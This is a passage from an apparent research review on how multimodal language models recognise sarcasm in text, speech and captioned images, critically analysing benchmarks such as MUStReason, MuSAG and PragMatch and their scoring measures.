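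The largest gain from added facts in any of these studies was more than nine points, for Qwen-3-8B on Indonesian tweets. Llama-3-8B gained nothing from the same procedure. Iskandardinata and colleagues attribute this to its weaker Indonesian, which would also have kept it from understanding the definitions. If they are right, looking up facts helps only a model that already knows the language fairly well.

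The results are less favourable when measured by accuracy. Qwen-3-8B was right on 60.8% of the Indonesian tweets without definitions and 66.7% with them, while XLM-R, an older language model trained on labelled Indonesian tweets, reached 88.9%. An earlier model's scores on the tweets match those of a program that always answers "sarcastic", which implies that about a quarter of the tweets are sarcastic and that a program that always answered "not sarcastic" would be right about 75% of the time.

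Web searches also sometimes failed. They correctly explained "wkwk" as laughter and "kw" as a label for counterfeit goods. But for "cie", a playful noise that Indonesians make to tease a couple, the search returned the Commission Internationale de l'Éclairage, which sets international standards for light and colour. A person from the community would never make that mistake, but a reader who doesn't know the local meaning can't easily notice it.

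There is less evidence on speech. Gao and colleagues reviewed 40 studies of sarcasm recognition in speech and found only seven that covered languages other than English. Speakers of English, French, Italian, German and Cantonese all use pitch to mark sarcasm, and slower speech and drawn-out syllables are common signs across languages. But the review reports substantial cultural differences in how speakers produce these cues and how listeners interpret them. It also cites work suggesting that people interpret sarcasm in a second language through their knowledge of the first. A system trained mostly on American television might similarly apply what it learned there to other languages.

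Comparing scores between languages does not settle whether world knowledge and culture are the hard part, because the collections differ in other ways. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025) covers English sitcom clips from MUStARD++ and a Chinese collection called MCSD. It describes the comparison as bilingual rather than cross-lingual because the two collections also differ in genre. In a separate test, Wan and colleagues trained the detector SEAF on English posts and reported a single score for SarcNet's English and Chinese posts combined, which does not show whether SEAF did worse in Chinese.

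### Facts that models know but do not use

Critics can agree that sarcasm requires knowledge but argue that large models already have it and fail to retrieve it when needed. These models have been trained on enough text to learn that picnics need dry weather and that Biden pardoned his son.

SEAF provides some of the best evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the background facts that improved the detector, but when Wan and colleagues asked it directly whether the posts were sarcastic, it was right only 65.3% of the time. Always answering "not sarcastic" would have been right 61.0% of the time. The model could state useful facts but made little use of them in its own judgement. But the detector had also learned from labelled posts, so the facts alone may not have been enough for either model.

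The SemEval results support the same conclusion. The models' own definitions helped slightly more than definitions from the web, although the two versions selected words differently. If a model improves after writing down what it already knows, it cannot have lacked the facts. But the method is unreliable, because it made Llama-3-8B clearly worse on MUStARD. GPT-4o-mini's unchanged d′ would also be expected if ConceptNet supplied only facts it already knew.

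Work on culture in general makes a similar distinction. *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (2025) argues that models may store cultural facts, such as a country's dining etiquette, without being able to interpret them in a particular situation. It introduces SAGE, a test built around such situations. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title. Neither paper is specifically about sarcasm, so they make the objection plausible but don't show how often it explains a misread post. To measure that, researchers could ask a model about each relevant fact separately, then count how many of its misreadings involve facts it got right.

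The objection is strongest for general knowledge and well-known events. It does not cover news from after a model's training data ends, and many sarcastic posts may be about such news when people write them. A web search can fill that gap if the model detects that it needs one. In the Indonesian test, the model searched only for words it had flagged as unfamiliar. A model that searched this way and mistook the Kennedy pardon for news would flag nothing, so it would not search.

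A model may know the dictionary meaning of a slang word but not how people in one forum use it, and the example of "cie" shows that the web may not help. Larger models presumably know more slang than Qwen-3-8B and Llama-3-8B, but Iskandardinata and colleagues lacked the hardware to run any. A high score on multiple-choice questions about cultural scenes, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B's on CulturalToM-VQA, does not show that a model would recognise a local joke.

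Models often lack the personal knowledge needed to recognize sarcasm, however much they have read. A reader who has never heard of the drought would take Giora's farmer at his word when he praises the weather. Similarly, a friend may know that the person who wrote a post hates picnics, while a model may not. Mistral misclassified a British comment that reads only "Haha yup!", which Srirag and colleagues marked as needing more context. Its meaning depends on what the writer was agreeing with, and the model did not receive that part of the conversation.

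## The view that models do not use what they see and hear

Nobody can make sense of "Haha yup!" without the rest of the conversation, but models also misread posts and clips that contain the clue they need. Some researchers think much of the trouble starts before any reasoning about intent, when the model misreads the face, the voice or the scene, or answers from the words alone.

Suppose a friend phones from the flooded picnic ground and says "Perfect weather for a picnic" in a weary voice. If a program transcribes the call and passes the text to a language model, the model receives the compliment without the weary tone. A vision-language model that gives the photo almost no weight has the same problem. Better Theory of Mind or more knowledge of picnics would not fix it.

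One earlier result already fits this view: Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions about social scenes almost as well without the pictures.

### Seven video models on television clips

Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *MUStReason*, examined whether video models fail to perceive the cues to sarcasm or fail to reason from them. They tested seven open models on 691 sarcastic and 674 non-sarcastic clips from a balanced version of MUStARD++. Five of the models cannot process sound, so the researchers gave them the transcript of the line instead.

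Without examples or special prompting, the models scored between 47.8% and 52.2%, whether or not the researchers asked for an explanation. A program that always answers "sarcastic" would score 50.6%. When they gave only a label, three of the seven models also had a macro-F1 within two points of that program's, so they were probably giving nearly the same answer to every clip.

The researchers then tried PragCoT, a longer prompt with three stages. The model first describes the words, sound, face and setting separately. It then picks the speaker's facial movements from a list and classifies the line as neutral, metaphorical, ironic or hyperbolic. Finally, it looks for a clash between these cues and gives a verdict. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an omni-modal model, did best with this prompt, at 59.5%. VITA, the other model that accepts sound, stayed at 49.6%.

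The middle stage helped Qwen2.5-Omni mostly through the words. The model's accuracy fell by 2.9 points without the question about the type of line, but by only half a point without the question about facial movements.

Saha and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how well the models' explanations matched reference explanations, on a scale from 1 to 5. The models' descriptions of what was visible got the highest ratings, while their accounts of tone of voice and intent did poorly. Reasoning that led to a correct answer averaged 3.02, and reasoning that led to a wrong one averaged 1.64. That gap is partly a result of the method, because an explanation for the wrong verdict will rarely resemble a reference explanation for the right one. When Qwen2.5-Omni was asked to explain its answers, its explanations often included the claim that it had received no audio, which is a more direct sign that it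 neglected sound.

The reference explanations have problems too. Separate programs described the scene, the face, the voice and the words, and Llama 3.1 then explained why the clip had its label. Two people checked 462 of these annotations and corrected 56%, mostly for perception errors, especially about facial expressions. The other 899 were checked only briefly, for irrelevant content. GPT-4.1 rated the uncorrected versions 4.51 out of 5 for agreement with the corrected ones, which suggests that many corrections were small. Still, the frequent errors about faces support the view that machines read them poorly.

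The best test of that view in *MUStReason* gives the models written descriptions of each channel, so they only have to reason from them. The table compares accuracy in that test with accuracy under PragCoT.

| Model | PragCoT, model perceives the clip itself | Written descriptions supplied |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 54.8% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 57.4% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 59.5% | 60.7% |
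| GPT-5 | | 65.6% |

If poor perception explained most of the errors, the descriptions should have helped much more than they did. Saha and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble with both perception and reasoning, and that reasoning is what limits Qwen2.5-Omni. However, the descriptions they call near-perfect also came from programs that turn each channel into text. Even a correct description, such as "assertive and slightly confrontational", leaves out most of what a listener hears. The experiment therefore probably underestimates how much perfect perception would help.

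### What sound adds to the transcript

*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* tests Qwen2.5-Omni on the same clips with every combination of inputs. The English clips come from sitcoms and the Chinese ones from stand-up comedy. The figures are macro-F1 scores for the model when it is given no examples or training.

| Input | English (MUStARD++) | Chinese (MCSD) |
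|---|---|---|
| Text | 53.9 | 58.4 |
| Sound | 58.6 | 56.3 |
| Video | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| Text and sound | 61.8 | 54.8 |
| Text and video | 57.7 | 55.4 |
| Sound and video | 60.8 | 56.5 |
| All three | 62.2 | 56.3 |

Among the 181 English clips, adding sound to the text corrected 24 errors and caused 13 new ones. Among the 406 Chinese clips, it corrected 34 and caused 43. Neither change in overall accuracy was statistically significant.

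On the Chinese clips, adding sound changed 77 of the model's answers, all from "not sarcastic" to "sarcastic". The share of sarcastic clips that the model found rose from 61% to 80%, but the share of other clips that it wrongly flagged rose from 44% to 64%. Its ability to tell the two apart, measured by d′, barely changed, from 0.44 to 0.47. The voice did affect the model's answers, but mostly by making it more likely to call any clip sarcastic.

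The poor results for video are harder to interpret because the model received sampled still frames, which can miss a quick eye-roll. The researchers attribute the results to how they represented the video and do not conclude that faces carry little information.

### Models that react to the wrong sounds

Yongjian Chen and colleagues looked for the sounds behind these false alarms in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, published in August 2026. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and the larger, newer Qwen3-Omni-30B on the same two collections. They first removed studio laughter and background noise from the recordings, because a laugh track could have served as a shortcut.

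They then gave the models five kinds of input:

- the transcript
- the spoken line
- the spoken line with the words filtered out
- the transcript with the spoken line
- the transcript with the filtered line

The filter removed all sound above 300 hertz, which keeps the melody and rhythm of speech but makes it unintelligible. Speech-recognition software got 91% of the characters wrong on the filtered English clips. With only filtered speech, neither model could reliably tell sarcasm from sincerity, and Qwen3-Omni labeled almost no clips sarcastic.

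Adding the spoken line to the transcript increased Qwen3-Omni's false alarms by 9.8% of all clips in English and 8.6% in Chinese. In the detailed results, missed sarcasm also fell by 7.5% of all clips in English and 9.7% in Chinese, although the abstract says that the spoken line did not help the models find true sarcasm. Since about half of the clips are sarcastic, Qwen3-Omni found roughly 15 more of every 100 sarcastic English clips and wrongly flagged roughly 20 more of every 100 sincere ones. Qwen2.5-Omni changed in the same direction in Chinese but hardly at all in English.

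The researchers report that adding the voice raised F1 on average. But in the largest part of the English collection, 841 clips, it lowered F1 for both models, from 67.2 to 65.5 for Qwen3-Omni and from 63.2 to 60.3 for Qwen2.5-Omni.

To explain the false alarms, Chen and colleagues measured 66 properties of the recordings. Sarcastic lines in the English clips tended to be louder, lower in pitch and longer than sincere ones. In the Chinese clips they were longer, with more pausing and more rises and falls in pitch. The sincere lines that the models mistook for sarcasm had a higher pitch and more frequent or more irregular pauses than other sincere lines. In English, then, the models treated high pitch as a sign of sarcasm, although sarcastic lines in these clips tended to be lower in pitch.

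Pitch is an unreliable cue in any case, since published studies disagree about whether speakers raise or lower it for sarcasm, even within English.

The researchers next edited sincere recordings that the models had classified correctly. They raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the pauses, by about half in the English clips. The models then labeled between 34% and 61% of the English clips and between 19% and 41% of the Chinese clips sarcastic. Qwen3-Omni had the highest rate, 60.5%, when given the transcript and filtered speech.

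These rates do not mean that the models misjudge 60% of ordinary sincere speech, because the models had judged every clip correctly before it was edited. Any disturbance, or simply running the model again, could only add errors. The editing also lowered the sound quality of the English clips by 0.3 points on an automatic five-point scale. In the opposite test, the researchers gave the false alarms a more ordinary pitch and ordinary pauses, which corrected 30% to 56% of them. All of those clips started out misjudged, so any change could only remove errors. Together, the two tests make a good case that pitch and pauses matter, but an equally noticeable change to some other property would show how many of the changed judgments are due to general instability.

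Qwen3-Omni writes out its reasoning before it answers. For the sincere line "You had no relationship!!", its reasoning described a "clear contradiction between words and tone" and concluded that the speaker was being sarcastic. The model compared the words with the tone, as the contradiction theory recommends, but found a clash where there was none.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview, from a different developer, showed a weaker version of the same problem. Adding the spoken line to the transcript raised its false-alarm rate by 13.2 percentage points in English and 4.6 in Chinese. The edits designed around the Qwen models' errors made it misjudge between 4.7% and 17.1% of the sincere clips, depending on language and input. Edits based on Gemini's own errors misled it more often in English, raising the rate by 21 points when it received only the recording. In Chinese, its false alarms were associated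 with louder, more variable speech. Gemini therefore also reacts to misleading features of the voice, but only some of them are the same ones that mislead the Qwen models. Chen and colleagues call this a broad failure of current models, but three models from two developers are limited evidence for that claim.

A small experiment with synthetic speech found a similar mismatch. In *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?*, Li, Nayak and Coler (2026) varied speech rate, pitch variation and loudness independently, which natural recordings do not allow. Listeners' ratings of sarcasm depended mainly on loudness, while the model tested gave more weight to speech rate. Loudness was also the clearest mark of sarcasm in the English sitcoms.

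### People and models on German satire

None of these tests shows how well people do with the same limited inputs. *MuSAG* (Scott, Züfle and Niehues, 2025) contains 214 statements from four German satirical television shows, 120 of them sarcastic. Three people judged each statement from sound and video together, and the majority verdict became the label. Other annotators judged each statement from the transcript, the sound or the silent video alone.

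The table gives macro-F1 on all 214 statements. The human scores are calculated from the published scores on the 155 statements with unanimous labels and the published differences in score between that subset and the full set.

| Input | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 82.3 | 81.7 | 62.1 |
| Sound | 83.7 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| Video without sound | 64.1 | 60.5 | 55.5 |
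| Transcript and sound | | 86.9 | 62.9 |
| Sound and video | source of the labels | 74.9 | 64.6 |
| All three | | 83.4 | 72.8 |

On the unanimous statements, people scored 87.9 from sound, 86.1 from the transcript and 68.6 from video. Scott and colleagues conclude that people rely mainly on sound and models mainly on text. Their conclusion about models is true of Gemini 2.5 Flash but not of Qwen2.5-Omni, which did better from sound than from the transcript.

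The first half is weaker than it looks. The people who listened to the recordings got the words as well as the voice, but they scored less than two points higher than the people who read the words. This suggests that the voice added little to the words in these shows.

Gemini scored 15 points lower when it received the recording instead of the transcript. If it had only transcribed the recording correctly and judged the text, it should have scored about the same. It may have misheard some words, or the voice may have misled it. Yet with both inputs it scored five points higher than with the transcript alone, so it can get something useful from the voice. With 214 statements, five points is roughly ten answers.

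Both models did worse when they were also given the 15 seconds that came before each statement. Gemini's score on sound and video fell from 74.9 to 52.2, about what random guessing would give. Qwen3-8B, working only from text, fell from 83.3 to 45.6. Since the text-only model fell even further, the failure cannot be a problem of hearing. The models may have lost track of which sentence they were supposed to judge.

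### When it makes sense to rely on the words

One objection is that much sarcasm is in the words, so it may be sensible for a model to rely on them. PC-MNet, Li and colleagues' trained detector for television clips, could learn from whichever channel helped. On MUStARD, it reached a macro-F1 of 75.1 from text alone, 67.9 from sound alone and 62.7 from video alone. All three together gave 81.6, so the voice and face add something, but most of the performance comes from the words.

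Speakers may rely less on their voice to convey sarcasm when the words are enough. In *A Functional Trade-off between Prosodic and Semantic Cues in Conveying Sarcasm*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared sarcastic phrases from television shows with neutral ones and found that the voice marked sarcasm less when the wording made it plain. For example, a listener hardly needs the tone to recognize "I love being ignored" as sarcastic. Wording and voice can also work together. In listening tests for *Modeling Sarcastic Speech* (2025), each kind of cue made synthetic speech sound more sarcastic.

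One result seems to contradict the objection, but it doesn't isolate tone of voice. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection*, the researchers also trained classifiers on the internal representations of several models, and sound was the best single channel in both languages. The classifier for sound used Qwen2-Audio, a model trained on speech and text, so its representations may contain the words too.

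The objection is weaker when the words give no clue. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) tested emotion recognition, which is related to sarcasm but simpler. Some items pair neutral words with an emotional voice. On these, adding the transcript to the recording often made Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models, including Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, less accurate, and they tended to answer "neutral". Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, at 41.7%.

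Words also interfere when models compare two recordings. In *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash judged speaking style correctly 83.8% of the time when both recordings had the same words, and did much worse when the words differed. The pattern reversed for emphasis: the model scored 43.5% when the words matched and 56.4% when they differed. When the words match, a model has to notice which one the speaker stressed from small differences in loudness, pitch and length. This is a problem for sarcasm because stressing a single word can turn praise into mockery.

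### Telling an ignored cue from a discounted one

If a model gives the same answers with and without the recording, it may be ignoring the voice, or it may be processing the voice correctly in examples where the voice adds nothing. A score for each channel cannot distinguish these possibilities. To do that, researchers need to keep the words fixed, change the voice, and know in advance whether the new voice should change the answer.

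*ParaS2S* (2025) tests whether systems use the voice. Its 600 synthetic utterances were made from 300 sentences and labelled sincere or sarcastic. The researchers screened out sentences whose wording gave the answer away. A system that ignores the voice would respond the same way to the sincere and sarcastic readings of a sentence. The weakness is that the voices are artificial, and people may sound different when they are sarcastic.

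The most complete design comes from Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, who start from natural recordings. For each item, they ask a model the same question about the original recording, a transcript, a synthetic reading of the transcript, and the transcript together with the recording. They then calculate two gains in accuracy:

S = (original recording) − (synthetic reading)

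H = (transcript and recording) − (transcript)

S and H both measure what the recording contributes beyond its words. S could be misleading if the synthetic voice sounds odd, and H could be misleading if the model combines text and sound badly, so the researchers trust a result only when the two measures agree.

They tested 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 92 tasks, including sarcasm in MUStARD. On 36 tasks where the transcript usually suffices, average gains were between −0.3 and 1.2 points for both the open models and Gemini, as expected if models rightly discount the voice. Another 30 tasks, including sarcasm, concern properties of the whole recording, such as the speaker or the emotion. On these, Gemini gained 27.7 points by S and 23.8 by H, while the open models gained only 9.8 and 8.0 on average. Gemini's gains show that the recordings contained useful information, so sensible discounting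 cannot fully explain the open models' smaller gains. These are averages over many tasks, so the gap for sarcasm alone may be different.

Peng and colleagues also checked whether the missing information was inside the models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal representations of Gemma-4 12B and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. A probe on an early layer of Gemma-4 identified which of two stretches of speech had the higher pitch 97.9% of the time. Gemma-4 itself answered the same question correctly 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing. The probes had an advantage, since they were trained on labelled examples and were given the start and end of each stretch. Even so, Gemma-4's representations evidently contained the pitch information, and the model did not use it in its answer. In such cases, training may help more than better audio perception, and researchers have begun to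 train models to reason about sarcasm, as in *SarcasmReasoner* (2026).

Voice assistants show the same unevenness outside sarcasm. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) compared 23 systems with a program that received only the words, and 11 of them acted on information in the audio beyond the words. They did so almost entirely on test items that stated the rule to follow. Only one of the seven commercial real-time voice agents was among the 11. An assistant that needs a rule before it reacts to tone of voice would struggle with sarcasm, since sarcastic speakers rarely explain what their tone means.

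Researchers could settle the question for sarcasm by combining the gains S and H with separate human judgements like those for the German shows. They would sort the clips by whether people change their verdict when they hear the recording instead of reading the transcript. A model that ignores the voice would gain nothing on either group, while one that discounts it sensibly would gain only on the clips where listening changes people's minds. For captioned images, they could keep the caption and change or remove the picture, as Mukhametsharip and colleagues did with PragMatch.

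## Whether models can tell a sarcastic contradiction from an accidental one

Someone who captions a photo of a flooded picnic table "Perfect weather for a picnic" contradicts the image on purpose. Replacing that caption with one from another photo also creates a contradiction, but an accidental one. A model that only looks for contradictions should call both posts sarcastic, so swapping captions tests whether a model also recognizes intent.

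*World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) describes a system that looks for contradiction by measuring how far a remark's literal meaning departs from what people would expect. The paper notes that a large gap may also come from exaggeration, humour or deception. In August 2026, Mukhametsharip and colleagues published PragMatch to measure how often models mistake an accidental contradiction for sarcasm.

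### One image, three captions

PragMatch has 1,000 images with three captions each. The sarcastic caption is the one originally posted with the image. The researchers drew these posts at random from the sarcastic part of the MMSD2.0 training set.

Gemma-3-27B, an open model, wrote the literal caption. Its instructions were to describe only visible objects and actions in one sentence, mention any written text briefly, and not guess at context or intentions.

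The mismatched caption describes a different image that looks similar, because a caption about cats on a sofa would be too easy to reject. For each image, the researchers used CLIP to find the five images that looked most like it. They then used RelSim to measure how similar the relations depicted in those images were to the relations in the original, and kept an image with low to moderate similarity. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote a literal description of that image, which became the mismatched caption. For the flooded table, the caption might be "A wooden bench stands on a lawn beside a lake."

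The models had to answer yes or no to the question "Is the caption sarcastic with respect to the image?" The right answer is yes for the first caption and no for the other two. Mukhametsharip and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then added the larger Qwen3-VL-32B and the smaller Phi-3.5-vision. Two people also judged 400 of the captions.

### Paired and grouped accuracy

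Ordinary accuracy scores each caption separately. Paired accuracy counts an image as correct only if the model gets both the sarcastic and the mismatched caption right, and grouped accuracy requires all three captions to be right. Tossing a coin for each caption would score 25% on paired accuracy and 12.5% on grouped accuracy. A program that always gives the same answer would score zero on both.

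The idea comes from *NaturalBench* (2024), a test of questions about photographs. Each item pairs two images with two questions so that the right answers alternate, and a model earns the group score only if it gets all four combinations right. This design was meant to stop models from scoring well without using the images, and many of the models tested gave the same answer for different images.

The table gives the PragMatch results, in percent, without chain-of-thought prompting. The "expected pairs" column is the product of the first two columns, which is the paired accuracy a model would have if its successes on the two kinds of caption were unrelated.

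| | Sarcastic right | Mismatched right | Literal right | Expected pairs | Actual pairs | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.7 | 98.0 | 94.4 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Idefics2-8B | 10.4 | 96.7 | 39.2 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.9 | 99.3 | 84.8 | 13.8 | 13.4 | 5.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 62.5 | 85.9 | 43.1 | 53.7 | 50.6 | 19.0 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 78.9 | 70.1 | 73.3 | 55.3 | 52.2 | 45.5 |
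| Qwen3-VL-32B | 86.6 | 86.3 | 83.2 | 74.7 | 73.9 | 63.7 |
| People | 71.5 | 100.0 | 93.5 | 71.5 | 71.5 | 67.5 |

Paired accuracy adds very little to the first two columns, because multiplying the accuracies in those columns comes within about three points of it for every model and for people. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, got 13.9% of the sarcastic captions and 99.3% of the mismatched ones right. The product is about 13.8%, and its actual paired accuracy was 13.4%.

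Paired accuracy can also mislead. A model that called 13.9% of captions sarcastic at random would get 0.139 × 0.861, or 12.0%, of the pairs right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B labeled sarcastic captions as sarcastic about 20 times as often as it did mismatched ones, yet its paired accuracy is only 1.4 points higher than the random model's. It scores below the coin-toss level mainly because it rarely answers yes.

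Mukhametsharip and colleagues also stress the gap between ordinary and grouped accuracy. LLaVA-1.6-7B drops from 74.2% to 19.0%, which they note is a bigger drop than coin-tossing would produce. But the 74.2% covers only the sarcastic and mismatched captions, and LLaVA got most of the literal ones wrong. Human accuracy also drops, from 85.8% to 67.5%, though people aren't confused about what sarcasm is.

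Qwen3-VL-32B scored 86.5% on ordinary accuracy and 63.7% on grouped accuracy, close to the human scores, but it made different errors. People never took a mismatched caption for sarcasm but missed more than a quarter of the sarcastic ones, some of which may be mislabelled. Qwen3-VL-32B missed fewer but called 13.7% of the mismatched captions sarcastic. The human figures are rough. The annotators agreed on only 77.5% of the sarcasm judgements (a kappa of 0.518), and 400 captions make at most 200 pairs, so the margin of error on the human paired score is at least six points either way.

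### A good ranking with a bad cut-off

Behind each yes or no is the score described at the start, the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". The model answers yes when the score is above zero. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores that cut-off and measures only whether sarcastic captions tend to score higher than the others:

AUROC = (sarcastic–other pairs in which the sarcastic caption scores higher) / (all sarcastic–other pairs)

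A random ranking gets 0.5, often written as 50, and a perfect one gets 1.

Suppose three sarcastic captions score −1, −2 and −4, and three mismatched ones score −3, −5 and −6. The sarcastic caption scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a sarcastic and a mismatched caption, so the AUROC is 0.89. But every score is below the cut-off of zero, so the model answers "no" to all six. With a cut-off of −2.5, it would get five of the six right.

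Qwen2.5-VL-7B separates sarcastic captions from mismatched ones well, with an AUROC of 90.0, but its cut-off is in the wrong place, so it finds only 13.9% of the sarcasm. InternVL2.5-8B finds even less sarcasm and has an AUROC of only 66.9, so moving its cut-off would help much less.

A better cut-off has to be set using labelled examples, and it may not work on new material. Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, tested 11 systems that check whether generated text is faithful to its source. Their average AUROC was 73.9, but when Opitz set each system's cut-off using other datasets, average accuracy was 64.0%, and the system with the best AUROC ranked second on accuracy. The same problem occurred with the trained detector SEAF when Wan and colleagues applied it to SarcNet.

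Qwen2.5-VL-7B also separates sarcastic captions from literal ones poorly, with an AUROC of only 62.3. It called 15.2% of the literal captions sarcastic, compared with 13.9% of the sarcastic ones. Any cut-off low enough to catch most of the sarcasm would also flag a large share of the literal captions.

### Why step-by-step reasoning blurs the difference

Mukhametsharip and colleagues also tried a chain-of-thought prompt. They told the model that it was an expert in sarcasm detection and asked it to describe the image, then the text, explain what the two mean together, state the author's intended message, and then answer yes or no. The table shows the share of each kind of caption that the models labeled sarcastic, with and without this prompt. The last column gives the AUROC for distinguishing sarcastic from mismatched captions.

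| Model | Sarcastic | Mismatched | Literal | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 8% → 65% | 2% → 60% | 6% → 17% | 66.9 → 63.1 |
| Idefics2-8B | 10% → 57% | 3% → 41% | 61% → 53% | 82.5 → 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14% → 71% | 1% → 39% | 15% → 42% | 90.0 → 73.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 63% → 97% | 14% → 70% | 57% → 62% | 85.5 → 74.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 87% → 90% | 14% → 86% | 17% → 27% | 93.5 → 73.0 |

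With the longer prompt, all five models in the table found more sarcasm, but they also labeled many more accidental mismatches sarcastic. Phi-3.5-vision, which is not in the table, found less sarcasm with the longer prompt, and its AUROC fell from 81.6 to 65.3.

The fall in AUROC means that the prompt worsened the order of the models' scores. If it had only made them more likely to say yes by raising every score by the same amount, AUROC would have stayed the same. The most likely cause is the step that asks for the author's intended message. A mismatched caption has no message about its image, but the prompt assumes one, and a capable model can usually invent it. Once Qwen3-VL-32B has written that the author is drawing an ironic contrast between a bench by a lake and a flooded table, "yes" is the natural answer. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but it would be easy to check by telling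 the model that the caption may have been paired with the image by mistake.

The measure may account for part of the fall. After a model writes out its reasoning, the final word is often nearly determined, so the scores cluster at the extremes and carry less information about how close the decision was.

Qwen3-VL-32B is the clearest case of a model mistaking clashes for sarcasm. With the short prompt, it called mismatched captions sarcastic slightly less often than literal ones, but with the long prompt, it did so more than three times as often as for literal ones. Models seem to make a similar mistake when reasoning about speech. In *When Models Hear What They Expect*, the sincere lines that the Qwen models mistook for sarcasm were closer in measured sound to ordinary sincere lines than to real sarcasm, although Qwen3-Omni's reasoning described a clash.

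### The captions differ in style

PragMatch has a serious weakness, which the paper itself reports. A simple classifier using the language model BERT, trained only on the captions, got 99.6% of captions and 99.3% of pairs right without seeing the images. The test captions came from images whose captions were not in the training data.

The sarcastic captions are tweets written by people, while the other two kinds are tidy one-sentence descriptions written by language models. A model can therefore solve the test by telling tweets from machine-written descriptions. LLaVA-1.6-7B, for example, got 71.6% of pairs right when it received only the caption and the question "Is the text sarcastic?" This matches the score of people who saw the images and is 21 points higher than LLaVA's score with the images.

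This undermines the most encouraging result. Mukhametsharip and colleagues argue from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's AUROC of 90 that the model has information about the relation between image and caption but doesn't use it in its decisions. That information could just as well be about style, because a model that rated tweets as more sarcastic than descriptions without considering the image would also get a high AUROC. The same doubt applies to Qwen3-VL-32B's near-human scores, although the image does help that model, whose paired accuracy falls from 73.9% to 53.8% without it.

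The low scores are more reliable than the high ones. A stylistic giveaway can only make the sarcastic captions easier to find, so it can't explain why three models missed more than 85% of them. When the researchers rebuilt the test from other images, those models still missed most of the sarcasm, 68% to 84% of it on the MMSD2.0 test set.

The rebuilt version also allows a fairer comparison because Gemma-3-27B wrote both the literal and the mismatched captions, so the two kinds differ only in whether they belong to the image. A model that treats a clash between caption and image as sarcasm should call the mismatched captions sarcastic more often. With the short prompt, LLaVA-1.6-7B called 40.5% of the mismatched and 40.6% of the literal captions sarcastic, so the mismatch seemed to make no difference. Qwen3-VL-32B called 16.8% of the mismatched and 36.1% of the literal captions sarcastic.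 Only Phi-3.5-vision called the mismatched captions sarcastic more often, by less than three points.

With a short question, none of the six models treated mismatches between image and caption in general as sarcasm. Mukhametsharip and colleagues say that LLaVA does, but most of its errors are on captions that describe the image correctly. This may be because the images come from sarcastic posts and often contain text. Gemma was told to mention that text, so some literal captions may repeat a joke printed in the picture. People also called 6.5% of the literal captions sarcastic and none of the mismatched ones.

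With the long prompt, Qwen3-VL-32B's bias towards clashes remains in the rebuilt test but is smaller, at 69% of mismatched captions against 48% of literal ones.

The annotators judged whether literal captions described their images and whether mismatched ones could pass as sarcastic, but nobody checked how badly the mismatched captions fit. If a neighbouring image was similar enough, its description may have been roughly true of the original too.

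### Edits that should not change the answer

The other results that hold up come from editing a single caption. The image and most of the text stay the same, so differences between tweets and machine-written descriptions can't explain a changed answer.

Mukhametsharip and colleagues added three kinds of cue to captions that were not sarcastic. Some edits added a word such as "lol", "haha" or "ironic". Others added tweet formatting, such as hashtags, capitals or a username placeholder. The rest added a claim that the image contained text, such as "Visible text in the image says: 'Yeah, right.'" Three people checked 150 edited captions, and by majority vote the correct answer stayed the same for 94%.

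The table shows how many mismatched captions the models still got right after each kind of edit, using the short prompt.

| Model | Unedited | Added word | Tweet formatting | Claimed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 85.9% | 40.4% | 50.7% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.3% | 78.9% | 88.3% | 76.1% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 70.1% | 11.9% | 80.9% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 86.3% | 23.9% | 84.2% | 63.5% |

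InternVL2.5-8B and Idefics2-8B hardly changed, but they answer no to almost everything, so there was little for the edits to disturb.

These edits work like shortcuts, surface features that go with a label without being the reason for it. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's output described a businessman relaxing on a beach as a humorous contrast between work and leisure, but its answer was that the caption was not sarcastic. Adding "lol" to the end of the caption changed the answer to sarcastic.

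The effect of "lol" is somewhat reasonable, since people do write it when they are joking. A model that checked the image would not find the claimed text, but one that trusted the caption would have good reason to suspect sarcasm, because "Yeah, right" is usually sarcastic. LLaVA's fall from 85.9% to 9.4% is therefore better evidence of whether it checks claims against the picture than of whether it understands intent, and the researchers acknowledge this. The result fits the view that models rely on the words and neglect the image.

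Removing such cues from sarcastic captions had a much smaller effect. LLaVA lost about two points on average and Qwen3-VL-32B about five. The better models could usually detect sarcasm without a cue, but adding one often made them label non-sarcastic captions as sarcastic.

### Rewording jokes in PunchBench

An earlier test, *PunchBench* (Ouyang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), changed the captions for a related reason. It contains 6,000 pairs of images and captions from earlier datasets, social media and cartoon websites. Half of the pairs have a humorous or sarcastic punchline.

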